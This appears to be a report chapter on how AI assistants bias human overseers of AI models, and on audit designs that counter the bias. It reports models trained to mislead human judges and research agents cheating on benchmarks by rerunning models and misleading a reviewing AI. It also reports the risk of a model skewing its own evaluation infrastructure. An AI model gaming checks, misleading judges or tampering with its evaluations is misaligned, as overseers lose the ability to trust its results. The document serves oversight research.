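The score was F1, which combines *precision*, the share of the model's labels that are also in the key, and *recall*, the share of the key's labels that the model found. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and ranges from 0 to 1. It suits rare themes better than accuracy does, because a model can be highly accurate on a rare theme without ever applying it.

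Suppose GPT-4 applies a theme to 20 excerpts. Annotators who haven't seen its labels apply the theme to ten, including seven of GPT-4's 20. With the annotators' labels as the answer key, GPT-4's precision is 0.35, its recall is 0.70 and its F1 is 0.47. If annotators who have seen GPT-4's suggestions accept eight more of them, the key grows to 18 excerpts, 15 of them shared with GPT-4, and F1 rises to 0.79 even though GPT-4's labels haven't changed. The counts are invented, but both F1 scores match the averages in the experiment.

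| Measure, New York excerpts | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's average F1 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people applied | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people applied | 8% | 28–38% |
| Excerpts labelled "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

The ranges cover the three ways of presenting the suggestions, and the other assisted figures come from the plain list. Llama's F1 rose by a similar amount, from 0.44 to 0.79. The difference in the last row would change a conclusion about the community as well as a score. Unaided annotators rarely found people citing data as a reason for their vaccine decisions, while assisted annotators found this reason almost five times as often.

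Suggestions didn't make annotators faster, but most assisted groups felt more confident. Annotators failed simple comprehension checks about equally often with and without suggestions, so the assisted annotators were probably still reading the excerpts. The suggestions may have mattered most when an excerpt was ambiguous.

The experiment has no independent record of the right labels, so the 0.47 isn't GPT-4's true score. Unaided annotators often disagreed with each other, and some of the labels they added after seeing suggestions may have been good labels they had overlooked. Schroeder and colleagues also note that crowdworkers may be easier to sway than specialists. Experts could check how much of the increase was genuine by judging the added labels without knowing where they came from.

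Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment had known answers, so it allows a rough check. The assistant was right on 60.5% of the 280 difficult sentences. Its score would have been about 58% if unassisted raters' verdicts had been used as the answer key, and about 74% if the verdicts had come from raters who had seen its reasoning and conclusions.

### How copying inflates a score

Suppose a model labels a fraction q of cases correctly. A reviewer sees each label, copies it with probability a, and otherwise works out the correct label independently. Whenever the reviewer copies, the model matches the key. Whenever the reviewer doesn't, the model matches the key only if it was right. Its apparent accuracy is therefore

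apparent accuracy = a + (1 − a)q

With a = 0.6 and q = 0.7, the measured accuracy is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88. The model makes 30 errors in 100 cases, but only 12 are counted. The other 18 are in the answer key, and a model trained on that key would learn them as correct answers.

The formula can also be written as q + a(1 − q), which shows that copying the model's labels inflates the result only when those labels are wrong. A reviewer who copies a correct label produces the same answer key as one who works it out. To estimate the inflation, an organisation therefore needs to know how many of the model's errors its reviewers accept.

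Copying can even reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a second model is right 90% of the time on a task with two possible answers, and its errors are unrelated to the first model's. When it is scored against the key above, it is marked wrong wherever it corrects an error that was copied from the first model. Its apparent accuracy is 0.6 × (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) + 0.4 × 0.9, or about 76%, while the first model scores 88% despite being less accurate.

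The usual check on labels is how often annotators agree. Copying makes this check unreliable too, because everyone copies from the same source. Suppose two reviewers working alone on a two-answer task are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. They agree on 68% of cases. If each now copies the 70%-accurate model 60% of the time, their agreement rises to about 77%, even though each reviewer's accuracy falls from 80% to 74%.

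### Ten tests with one blind spot

An overseer usually has several pieces of evidence, but pieces from the same assistant can fail together. Suppose ten tests each have a 50% chance of missing a fault. If the misses are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 1 in 1,024. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that all ten share a blind spot, perhaps because the assistant writes scenes that the target recognises as tests. The chance that all ten miss the fault is then about 1 in 5. Each test can still miss it half the time on average, so examining the tests one by one wouldn't reveal the problem. Adding 90 more tests with the same blind spot would barely help.

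Suppose an overseer deciding whether a model is safe starts with a 10% belief that the fault exists, the tests never raise false alarms, and all ten come back clean. The chance that the fault exists then drops to about 1 in 9,200 if the tests are independent, but only to about 1 in 46 if they may share a blind spot.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives a similar example in which an AI agent writes ten papers, each with evidence that the next model isn't secretly pursuing its own goals. If all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, they provide much less reassurance than ten independent findings. Even if every paper reports its results correctly, the combined conclusion could be badly overconfident.

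AI judges do share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, and Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, both express this as an effective number of independent judges. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The measure describes how much averaging over the panel reduces uncertainty, and doesn't predict how accurate its majority vote will be.

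| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Kohli: nine models from seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |

The three leading models in the second row were each right on 91–93% of the comparisons, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated among leading models from different companies as among Google's models, so using different companies' models didn't solve the problem. Combining leading models with weaker open ones gave more independent evidence, though on one dataset the majority vote of the three leading models alone was more accurate.

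In Kohli's main test, nine models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When the models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, far below the near-certainty that nine independent votes would give.

Earlier studies also found that different models tend to make similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between three models' forecasting errors. Some of that correlation is unavoidable,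 because everyone who thought an event unlikely is wrong in the same direction when it happens.

Using a different AI as the assistant than the one being evaluated only partly protects against inflated scores. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others, the key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially related ones, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, Llama's labels agreed with GPT-4's (F1 of 0.62) much more than either model's labels agreed with those of unaided people. A person who consulted both models could easily have mistaken that agreement for evidence that the labels were correct.

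### Why errors in AI research may escape reviewers

Bowkis and colleagues argue that as safety assessments come to rely more on research by AI agents, an assessment could be convincing but catastrophically wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. Some of this research involves tasks with no clear criteria for success, where human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much an honesty test reveals about a model's honesty. Human researchers also make errors on these tasks, but the paper's abstract gives four reasons why AI errors may be harder to catch. The evidence is stronger for some of these reasons than for others.

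One reason is *optimisation pressure*. Developers train models to produce work that people approve of, which removes only the errors people notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to earn high ratings from people, usually through a second model that predicts those ratings. The researchers applied it to small models that answered questions about long stories and to one that wrote programs, using rewards meant to imitate human approval. They then asked 35 freelancers and ten students to judge answers from before and after training.

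Training barely improved correctness, but judges accepted many more of the wrong answers. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, acceptance rose from 41.0% to 65.1% and from 46.7% to 70.2% in two versions of the story task, and from 29.6% to 47.9% in programming. The trained models invented or selected evidence more persuasively and contradicted themselves less. They also wrote wrong programs that passed every test the judges ran. Judges spent at least as long on the trained models' answers as on the earlier ones, so the increase wasn't due to rushing. The study didn't test how judges performed without AI help, so it measures how convincing the answers became rather than over-reliance.

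*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, later reported serious problems in the training setup for the story task. The code had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer, and the model that supplied the reward never received the story. When Chandna and colleagues restored the text and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, with no sign that the model was gaming the reward. The gaming also disappeared when they used the newer model but left the stories cut short, which suggests that the original result was fragile. They reran only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human study.

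People in Wen and colleagues' experiment did accept more wrong answers. The criticism concerns the cause. Neither the model nor its reward could distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, which would be a strange way to train a model to answer questions about stories. Wen's team replied that reviewers with little time do have limited information. This situation is also close to what Bowkis and colleagues mean by a task that is hard to supervise. The study is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training, but it shows what can happen when a model can learn only to get approval. In a further test, Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead. Accuracy improved, and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often.

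Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI agents to make *alien mistakes*, which people don't look for because people don't make them. In their example, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under test what the test is about. There is some evidence that AI errors have their own pattern. More than half of the wrong labels in Kohli's unanimous errors were "contradiction", although that was the right answer for only about one item in six. The programs in Wen and colleagues' study also contained fewer of the common mistakes that reviewers check for first, though limits on code length may have affected how the model wrote. This evidence doesn't show that people find unfamiliar errors harder to catch, and a strange file name might be easier to spot than a plausible misreading of a result.

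The claim that future research may depend on reasoning people cannot follow is mostly a prediction. In the nearest evidence, another AI rated the methods of Chen and colleagues' automated researchers as growing more complex during a run, but people could still read the mini-papers describing them. People can test a method they don't understand if it has a measurable effect. Such a test doesn't help when the reasoning they can't follow is about whether the measurement is meaningful.

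*Correlated errors* have the most direct support. But the claim is that AI work is more correlated than human work, and human researchers also share training and fashions. Bowkis and colleagues themselves cite the nineteenth-century physicists who believed that light travelled through an invisible ether. In a rare comparison using the same measure, Kohli's study found that human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes across three datasets, while the nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the answer key was the majority view of 100 of them, and some of the models' shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

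AI agents can converge on research methods as well as on verdicts. Of the methods that Chen and colleagues' agents proposed for reducing sycophancy, 98% used the same basic technique from an earlier paper. For power-seeking, 95% used one family of training methods. The agents may have converged because these techniques work. But if one of them had a hidden flaw, many apparently separate successes would share it.

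In their introduction, Bowkis and colleagues add a fifth reason, the large volume of AI research, which leaves reviewers less time for each piece and creates more hidden connections between pieces. Time was already short in Bowman's audit, which had about three and a half seconds available per transcript.

### Replacing the reviewer with a benchmark

The public benchmarks that Chen and colleagues used are one answer to this argument. When a benchmark compares outputs with a fixed answer, nobody can copy the model's suggestion into the answer key, so the inflation described above does not occur. For all ten failures that Chen and colleagues studied, the best methods their agents found also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, which is much better evidence than a reviewer's approval of a well-written report.

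Human and AI judgement still affect the results at other points. Before accepting each benchmark, the researchers inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses to decide whether it actually measured deception or sycophancy. Some benchmarks use an AI judge to grade free-form answers or whole conversations. If that judge grades polite evasion as honesty, a method that teaches polite evasion will score well.

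Agents can also exploit a benchmark without improving the model. In 26 of the 39 cheating attempts the monitor detected, agents reran the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. In eight, they tried to mislead the AI that reviewed proposals. Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three on its leaderboard, so the safeguards seem to have worked against the cheating that the monitor detected.

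In one extension of the study, automated audits replaced the benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve the behaviour of an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, and used scores from Petri's judge model to decide which training data worked. After about 60 hours, the improved version scored 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. One AI was working to satisfy another AI's judgement, so a fault that neither recognised would not lower the score.

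Overseers may also lack benchmarks where they need them most. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and its own evaluations

An assistant that helps write the software used to evaluate an AI can distort the results before any overseer sees them. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that its staff used the model extensively to debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such access to influence how its capabilities are measured. It also warned that, with short deadlines, "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

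Anthropic didn't think this posed a significant risk for Opus 4.6, because it believed its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own, and it had found no evidence of such goals in this one. That lack of evidence is less reassuring because the model had worked on the infrastructure for its own evaluations. The system card doesn't specify which evaluations the model helped with, so it is hard to judge how much this weakens the conclusion. Nothing in the card suggests that the model tampered with any result.

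Accepted suggestions could distort the results even if the AI assistant had no bad intentions. Engineers usually start debugging when a result looks wrong, so someone will probably investigate a bug that makes a capable model fail an easy task. But a bug that stops a test from detecting misbehaviour produces a clean score, which may be what everyone expected. An assistant that fixes only the problems it is asked to fix would leave that bug in place. A person debugging the same code could make the same mistake, but would be less likely to share the blind spots of the AI being tested.

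The card also shows how much a release decision can depend on human judgement. Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the benchmark thresholds below which Anthropic could easily rule out a higher level of risk from automated AI research, so the company relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher or engineer with existing or near-future tools, though some thought it could with sufficiently powerful ones. A separate team reviewed the capability findings, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the company's safety policy made the final decision. Any influence the model had on the impressions, analyses and test results they received could also have affected that decision.

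## Changing what overseers see and when they see it

An overseer who records a verdict before seeing the assistant's cannot have copied it. Answering first is the best-known form of *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think before they rely on advice. Other forms delay the advice or hide it until someone asks for it.

### Answering before seeing the advice

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forms of cognitive forcing with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, found the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons, but it picked the wrong ingredient to replace in a quarter of the meals. Some designs showed the suggestion at once. The forcing designs showed it only after participants had given their own answer, waited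 30 seconds or clicked a button.

| Design | Found the right ingredient, all meals | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and reasons shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points when they appeared immediately and by 22 points with forcing, so forcing removed nearly half of the over-reliance. Overall accuracy hardly changed, and judging from the averages, forcing lowered accuracy by about five points on meals where the AI was right. The three forms of forcing had similar effects, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait.

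Participants who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so an organisation that lets auditors choose their favourite review tool could end up with the one that causes the most over-reliance. On the full task of choosing both ingredients, forcing helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than it helped others, though both groups got better at finding the ingredient to replace.

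Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested more directly whether it matters when people see AI advice. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, trainee teachers in China chose a teaching plan and the reason for it. Half of the AI recommendations were misleading. On those, trainees who answered before seeing the recommendation got both parts right 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for trainees who saw it first. A group without AI did about as well as those who answered first, so there was no detectable over-reliance among trainees who answered first.

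When the recommendations were good, the two groups scored 65.2% and 66.2%. The true cost of answering first may be larger than that one-point gap. After adjustment for trainees' earlier scores it was closer to four or five points, and the results are compatible with anything from a small gain to a loss of about 12 points. Suppose answering first gains 16 points when the assistant is wrong and loses 4.5 when it is right. If p is how often the assistant is right, answering first raises accuracy when

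16(1 − p) > 4.5p

which means that p must be below about 78%. If accepting a wrong verdict is ten times as costly as rejecting a right one, the limit rises to about 97%. Auditors may not react as trainee teachers do, but the calculation suggests that answering first can lower average accuracy with a good assistant and still be worthwhile in an audit.

Cognitive forcing also failed in an experiment cited by *AI Watchdog* (2026). The 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent, and none of the three forcing procedures reduced the influence of biased AI advice. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three changes to a language model's advice: adding a disclaimer, highlighting words where the model's uncertainty was high, and removing the direct answer. Each change reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions, but helping people use the advice well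 proved harder. Some of these procedures may make people follow less advice overall, whether it is good or bad.

### Reading scans before the AI's marks appear

Radiologists have long debated when to look at a computer's marks on a scan. In *concurrent reading*, the marks are visible from the start, and in *second reading*, the radiologist reads the scan before seeing them. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists' Assessment*, a review of research on lung nodules, found two studies that compared these methods. Radiologists detected about two percentage points more of the nodules with second reading, but took longer. The reviewers still consider concurrent reading much more feasible because radiologists have full schedules.

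*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared reading alone before seeing the AI's output with seeing it immediately. In the study, 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. On the findings with the clearest answers, when the AI was wrong, those who read alone first were right 66% of the time, compared with 62% for the others. When the AI was right, those who read alone first were right 94% of the time, compared with 96% for the others. The AI was right on 94% of all findings, so the small loss when it was right outweighed the larger gain when it was wrong. Overall accuracy was 90% for those who read alone first and 91% for the others, a difference too small to establish with a group this size. Reading alone first did not take measurably longer, though reading times varied widely.

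The radiologists who read first revised only 5% of the findings on which they disagreed with the AI. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes a similar problem in work by Agarwal and colleagues (2023), whose radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and on average did no better with them than without them. People who answer first can therefore anchor on their own answer instead of the AI's. An auditor who has already called a transcript harmless might dismiss a judge model's correct warning about it.

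Other radiologists changed their minds too readily. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which researchers falsified some of an AI's output. Radiologists followed the false output in 65 of 180 cases when they saw it before reading the image. When they saw it after recording their own reading, they abandoned a correct answer for it in 61 of 180. This shows that a recorded answer is weak protection if people can revise it without re-examining the image. The similar counts don't prove that reading first was useless, because the first count may include mistakes the radiologists would have made anyway.

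Seeing the AI's advice first can even be better when that advice is good. *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) found higher diagnostic accuracy when the AI went first. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a trial with 70 doctors, found no significant difference in overall scores (85% with the AI first and 82% with the doctor first). On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher. The AI alone scored about 90%, and the researchers planted no errors.

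An AI that sees a person's answers before giving its own may repeat them. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The researchers had instructed the model to analyse the case independently before considering those answers. In 48% of a sample of these cases, its list of possible diagnoses still included all three of the doctor's, compared with 3% when it had not seen the doctor's answers. An auditor who gives the assistant a list of suspicions could likewise get the same list back and mistake it for a second opinion.

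### Labels, cut-offs and missing advice

In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, a red triangle appeared beside every finding that the AI rated at 60% confidence or more. Radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately reported 20% of the findings just below that cut-off and 48% of those just above it. For radiologists who first read the images without the AI, the figures were 25% and 40%. A few points of confidence can't justify such a jump, so the triangle itself probably influenced them. A dashboard that colours transcripts red above a sabotage score of, say, 0.6 could have the same effect on auditors, who might clear a transcript that scores 0.59 but judge one that scores 0.61 to be sabotage.

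*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that hiding only an AI's low-confidence advice reduced the harm to clinicians' decisions overall but increased false negatives. Clinicians may have taken the missing advice as reassurance, as mammogram readers seem to have done with unmarked images. An audit that hides scores should hide all of them until the overseer has finished grading.

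### What forensic examiners see first

Forensic scientists face a similar problem, because seeing a possible match can change how they interpret a crime-scene fingerprint. In 2004 the FBI wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, to a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings. The US Justice Department's inspector general later found that examiners had reinterpreted unclear details in the crime-scene print after seeing Mayfield's.

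Dror and colleagues (2015) proposed *linear sequential unmasking* to prevent this. The examiner first studies the crime-scene print and records its features, with a level of confidence in them, and only afterwards sees the suspect's print. The examiner may still revise the first analysis, within limits, but must document each change. A reviewer can then check what the examiner thought before seeing the suspect's print.

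Computers add a further source of bias when they search databases for possible matches and rank the results. In *The Impact of Human–Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (2012), Dror and colleagues inserted altered lists into the normal casework of 23 fingerprint examiners. The examiners received 3,680 lists, each with 15 candidates. The researchers varied the position of the true match, and this affected how often examiners missed it. Examiners were also more likely to declare a false match near the top of a list, even when the true match was further down.

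The experiment shows that a ranking can bias experts, but it doesn't test whether sequential unmasking prevents the bias. Shuffling the candidates and hiding their scores would remove the cue. In an audit, shuffling all the transcripts would also discard useful information, since Bowman found the saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. A compromise is to select a batch of high-scoring transcripts, add some low-scoring ones at random, and shuffle the batch. The overseer still reads the most suspicious transcripts but can't tell which ones they are.

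Unmasking could also cover the purpose of a test. An overseer who knows that a seed instruction was about sabotage may mistake a clumsy deletion for sabotage. If the overseer first reads the transcript without the seed, they have to describe what the target did before learning what the test was meant to reveal. But a reader who doesn't know what to look for may overlook a subtle fault, so a second reading with the seed is still necessary.

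### Criticism and evidence in place of an answer

An assistant can also wait for the overseer's conclusion and then criticise it. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues tested this in *Interactive Critiquing as a Form of Decision Support* (1999) with 32 blood-bank technologists, who had to identify antibodies in patients' blood. The computer monitored their work and alerted them when they skipped a check or ruled out an antibody without good reason. It did not propose answers, unlike the computer in the flight-planning experiments, which Smith had also worked on.

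Technologists with the critic made no wrong identifications in the cases its knowledge covered, while some of those without it did. They also did no worse on a case the critic was not equipped to handle. These results are encouraging because the technologists still did the whole task themselves, so they had their own analysis to rely on. But the critic applied fixed rules about a well-understood procedure, and auditing has few such rules. A critic that raises no objection can also give false reassurance, as a code review with no comments can.

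A language model may also be a worse critic than a rule-based program because it may repeat what its user has told it, as the AI in Everett and colleagues' trial tended to do with doctors. An auditor could ask the assistant to record its own assessment, preferably in a separate conversation, before showing it the auditor's draft.

In *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposed a related design called *evaluative AI*. The person chooses which hypotheses to consider, and the machine supplies evidence for and against each without recommending one. Miller's paper contains no experiment, but *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) later tested the idea. It found that, compared with giving recommendations, evaluative AI improved the accuracy of people's decisions and reduced reliance, but slightly increased under-reliance.

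This differs from having a model argue for both answers because the hypotheses come from the person. It cannot help with a hypothesis that nobody thought of, which is a serious limitation in an audit. The assistant's choice of evidence can also mislead, because an auditor who asks for evidence that the target hides its mistakes will see only the transcripts the assistant selects.

### Explanations that make checking cheap

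Explanations did not clearly protect clinicians from bad AI advice in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023), a randomised study in JAMA with 457 US hospital clinicians. The clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure in written cases with chest X-rays, and were right 73% of the time without AI. Advice from a systematically biased AI lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the AI also highlighted the areas of the X-ray that had influenced it, which should have helped clinicians spot bad reasoning, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI. The 2.2-point difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance.

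Some of the highlighted areas had no bearing on the diagnosis, which could have alerted the clinicians. But the highlighting showed only which parts of the X-ray influenced the AI, so clinicians still had to interpret the X-ray themselves to find out whether the AI's conclusion was right. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants and concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable but are often not enough to improve decisions. They warn that explanations that are too technical or too simple can strengthen misplaced trust, and they recommend designs that make users verify the AI's advice.

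Explanations can reduce over-reliance if they make the AI's answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations did so only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. This may be why quotations were safer than reasoning for DeepMind's fact-checkers, who could compare a quotation directly with the claim. Exceptions to the pessimistic findings include the mammography experiment with falsified output, in which explanations significantly reduced both kinds of error, according to AuntMinnieEurope.

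A judge model could make an accusation of sabotage easy to check by citing the exact line that shows it, such as one where the target deleted a backup. A clean verdict can't be checked this way, because no single line proves that a long transcript contains no sabotage. The judge could list every point at which the target deleted a file, changed a permission or reported a result, so that the overseer can check those actions first, but the overseer would still have to trust that the list was complete.

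### Warnings, training and accountability

Warnings are the easiest remedy to implement. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested them in three experiments. Participants classified images of imaginary tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI gave correct advice on most samples but was always wrong about one mixture of dark and light cells. The table shows how often participants misclassified that mixture while the AI's advice was visible.

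| Experiment | No warning | Warning or reliability figure | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 175 people | 29% | 13% ("20% wrong") or 20% ("80% correct") | Not tested |
| Second, 198 people | 24–35% | 15–19% | Not tested |
| Third, 243 people | 35% | 32% | 4% |

The ranges in the second row cover two versions of the task. In the first experiment, stating the error rate helped significantly compared with saying nothing, but only in the second half of the assisted samples. The difference between "20% wrong" and "80% correct" was not significant. A general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes helped in the second experiment but had no clear effect in the third while the AI was in use.

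The third experiment is the most informative because it has an unassisted baseline. Even with a warning, wrong advice raised the error rate by 28 percentage points on a task that people could do almost perfectly alone. This happened even though most participants who received AI advice said they had noticed errors in it. On average, these participants estimated the advice's error rate at about 20%, close to the true 16.7%.

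Some of the effect also remained after the AI was removed. When everyone classified new samples without help, people who had worked with the AI and received no warning misclassified the critical mixture 24% of the time, compared with 15% for those who had been warned and 6% for those who had never had AI advice. An auditor who switches off the assistant halfway through a session may therefore keep making some of its mistakes.

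Teaching people more about AI doesn't reliably help either. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025), high school students solved math puzzles with advice that was wrong half the time. Some students first read a text explaining how ChatGPT works, what its limitations are and how to use it. Overall, students accepted wrong advice 52.1% of the time. Reading the text did not significantly reduce that rate, and it made students ignore correct advice more often.

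Training to reduce diagnostic errors has had mixed results too. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals who learned about cognitive errors made fewer diagnostic mistakes. In another study, training medical students in cognitive forcing did not reduce their errors. The successful trial taught professionals about specific errors in one diagnosis, so auditors might learn more from reviewing transcripts that earlier judge models misjudged than from a general course on AI.

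Accountability has better support, but its effect depends on what people are accountable for. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) again used the flight simulator and told some students that they would have to justify their performance. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors, but those accountable for other parts of the task did not. External accountability made no clear difference among the airline pilots whom Mosier and Skitka had tested earlier, though pilots who felt responsible for their own performance checked the automation more and made fewer errors.

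An audit manager who asks only whether the report arrived on time is unlikely to get this benefit. Accountability can also backfire if auditors can blame the judge model when they wrongly follow it but take the blame alone when they wrongly overrule it. Managers can reduce that imbalance by asking auditors for a reason whether they agree or disagree with the model.

### An audit session in eight steps

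The following session combines the remedies that seem most useful for judging a new model. Nobody has tested the whole sequence. Each step includes a note on whether its evidence comes from people judging AI or from another field.

1. Before opening the assistant, the overseer writes down what might be wrong with the target and drafts at least one test case for each idea. This is an inference from the trainee teachers and the flight-planning experiments. The only direct support is one image-generator auditor's preference for starting without suggestions.

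2. The overseer asks the assistant for its own hypotheses and test cases without showing it the first list. The wider range of tests in the shopping-chatbot audit is direct evidence for asking. Keeping the overseer's list hidden is an inference from the AI that repeated doctors' diagnoses.

3. For each hypothesis on the combined list, the overseer writes down what result would count against it and adds a test that could produce that result. If the suspicion is that the target sabotages work when it learns of its replacement, the same scene should also run without any mention of a replacement. Practitioners who audited language models did collect one-sided tests, but no experiment has measured whether this step corrects the problem.

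4. The assistant runs the tests and the judge model scores them out of sight. A program selects transcripts with high scores, transcripts whose scores vary between runs and a random sample of the rest, then shuffles them. Bowman's exercise supports reading the high scores, and DeepMind's fact-checking experiment supports sending uncertain cases to people. The shuffling is an inference from fingerprint work.

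5. The overseer reads each transcript, describes what the target did, and records a grade and a level of confidence. The over-reliance of DeepMind's raters is direct evidence for hiding the judge model's verdict at this stage. The benefit of recording a grade and then seeing the verdict is an inference from teaching and medicine.

6. The program reveals the judge model's score and the lines it relied on. If the two grades differ by more than an agreed amount, the overseer rereads the transcript before deciding, and gives a short reason for keeping or changing the grade. The original grade stays on record. The rereading and the record are inferences from radiology and forensic science. The experiment with emissions figures gives more direct support for keeping the reason short, so that disagreeing stays easy.

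7. The overseer drafts a conclusion, and a fresh copy of the assistant, which has already assessed the transcripts, looks for evidence against it. Experiments with CriticGPT show that AI criticism can help people find faults in an AI's code. Using it to challenge the overseer's own conclusion is an inference from the blood-bank study.

8. The overseer writes the main findings before reading any summary by the assistant, and notes which hypotheses came from whom. This is also an inference, though the many unedited AI drafts in the chatbot audit give a reason for it.

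The procedure is slow. Reading 40 transcripts at two minutes each would take 80 minutes of a two-hour session, leaving 40 minutes for everything else. Automated scoring would still cover the other transcripts, but the overseer would have no independent opinion of them. If time runs short, the overseer can shorten the later steps or read fewer transcripts. The first step is worth keeping in full because it may take only ten minutes and the overseer cannot do it properly after seeing the assistant's list.

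## Checking the overseers: planted errors, unassisted search and legal duties

An organisation could follow all eight steps and still not know whether its overseers catch the assistant's mistakes. Counting how often they agree with it is not enough. An external audit of VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases, but that figure doesn't show whether they caught its mistakes. To find out, someone has to test the overseers with known mistakes or check material they did not examine.

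### Planted errors

Some airports insert fake threats into screeners' X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and tell screeners at once whether they caught or missed one, a practice called threat image projection. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), recommends it as an example for people who oversee automated decisions. According to the EDPS, the practice prevents complacency, but the guidance gives no figures on how well it works. The idea is plausible, because people miss fewer targets when targets are more common.

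The same effect complicates measurement. If an organisation plants errors for one week a year and tells its staff, it learns how they behave when they expect errors. To learn how they usually behave, it would have to spread the planted errors across ordinary work.

In an AI audit, the organisation could take a transcript in which a model with an implanted fault sabotages a task, then change the judge model's score from 0.9 to 0.1. An overseer who reads the transcript and leaves the score unchanged has accepted a wrong verdict. To test whether overseers notice omissions, the organisation could delete an obvious hypothesis from the assistant's list and see whether anyone adds it. Someone outside the audit needs to record the planted errors and remove them before the results go into a report.

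Suppose the overseers catch 14 of 20 planted errors. Their catch rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%, so they could be missing about half of such errors or only one in seven. A team that caught 10 of 20 might be just as good. Narrowing the interval to about 10 percentage points either side would take roughly 80 planted errors, and a small team might need several audits to check that many.

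A catch rate also means little without a false alarm rate, since an overseer who rejects every verdict will catch all 20 planted errors. If the overseers who caught 14 wrongly challenged 5% of the correct verdicts, their sensitivity was about 2.2, where 0 means guessing. If they wrongly challenged 40%, it was about 0.8.

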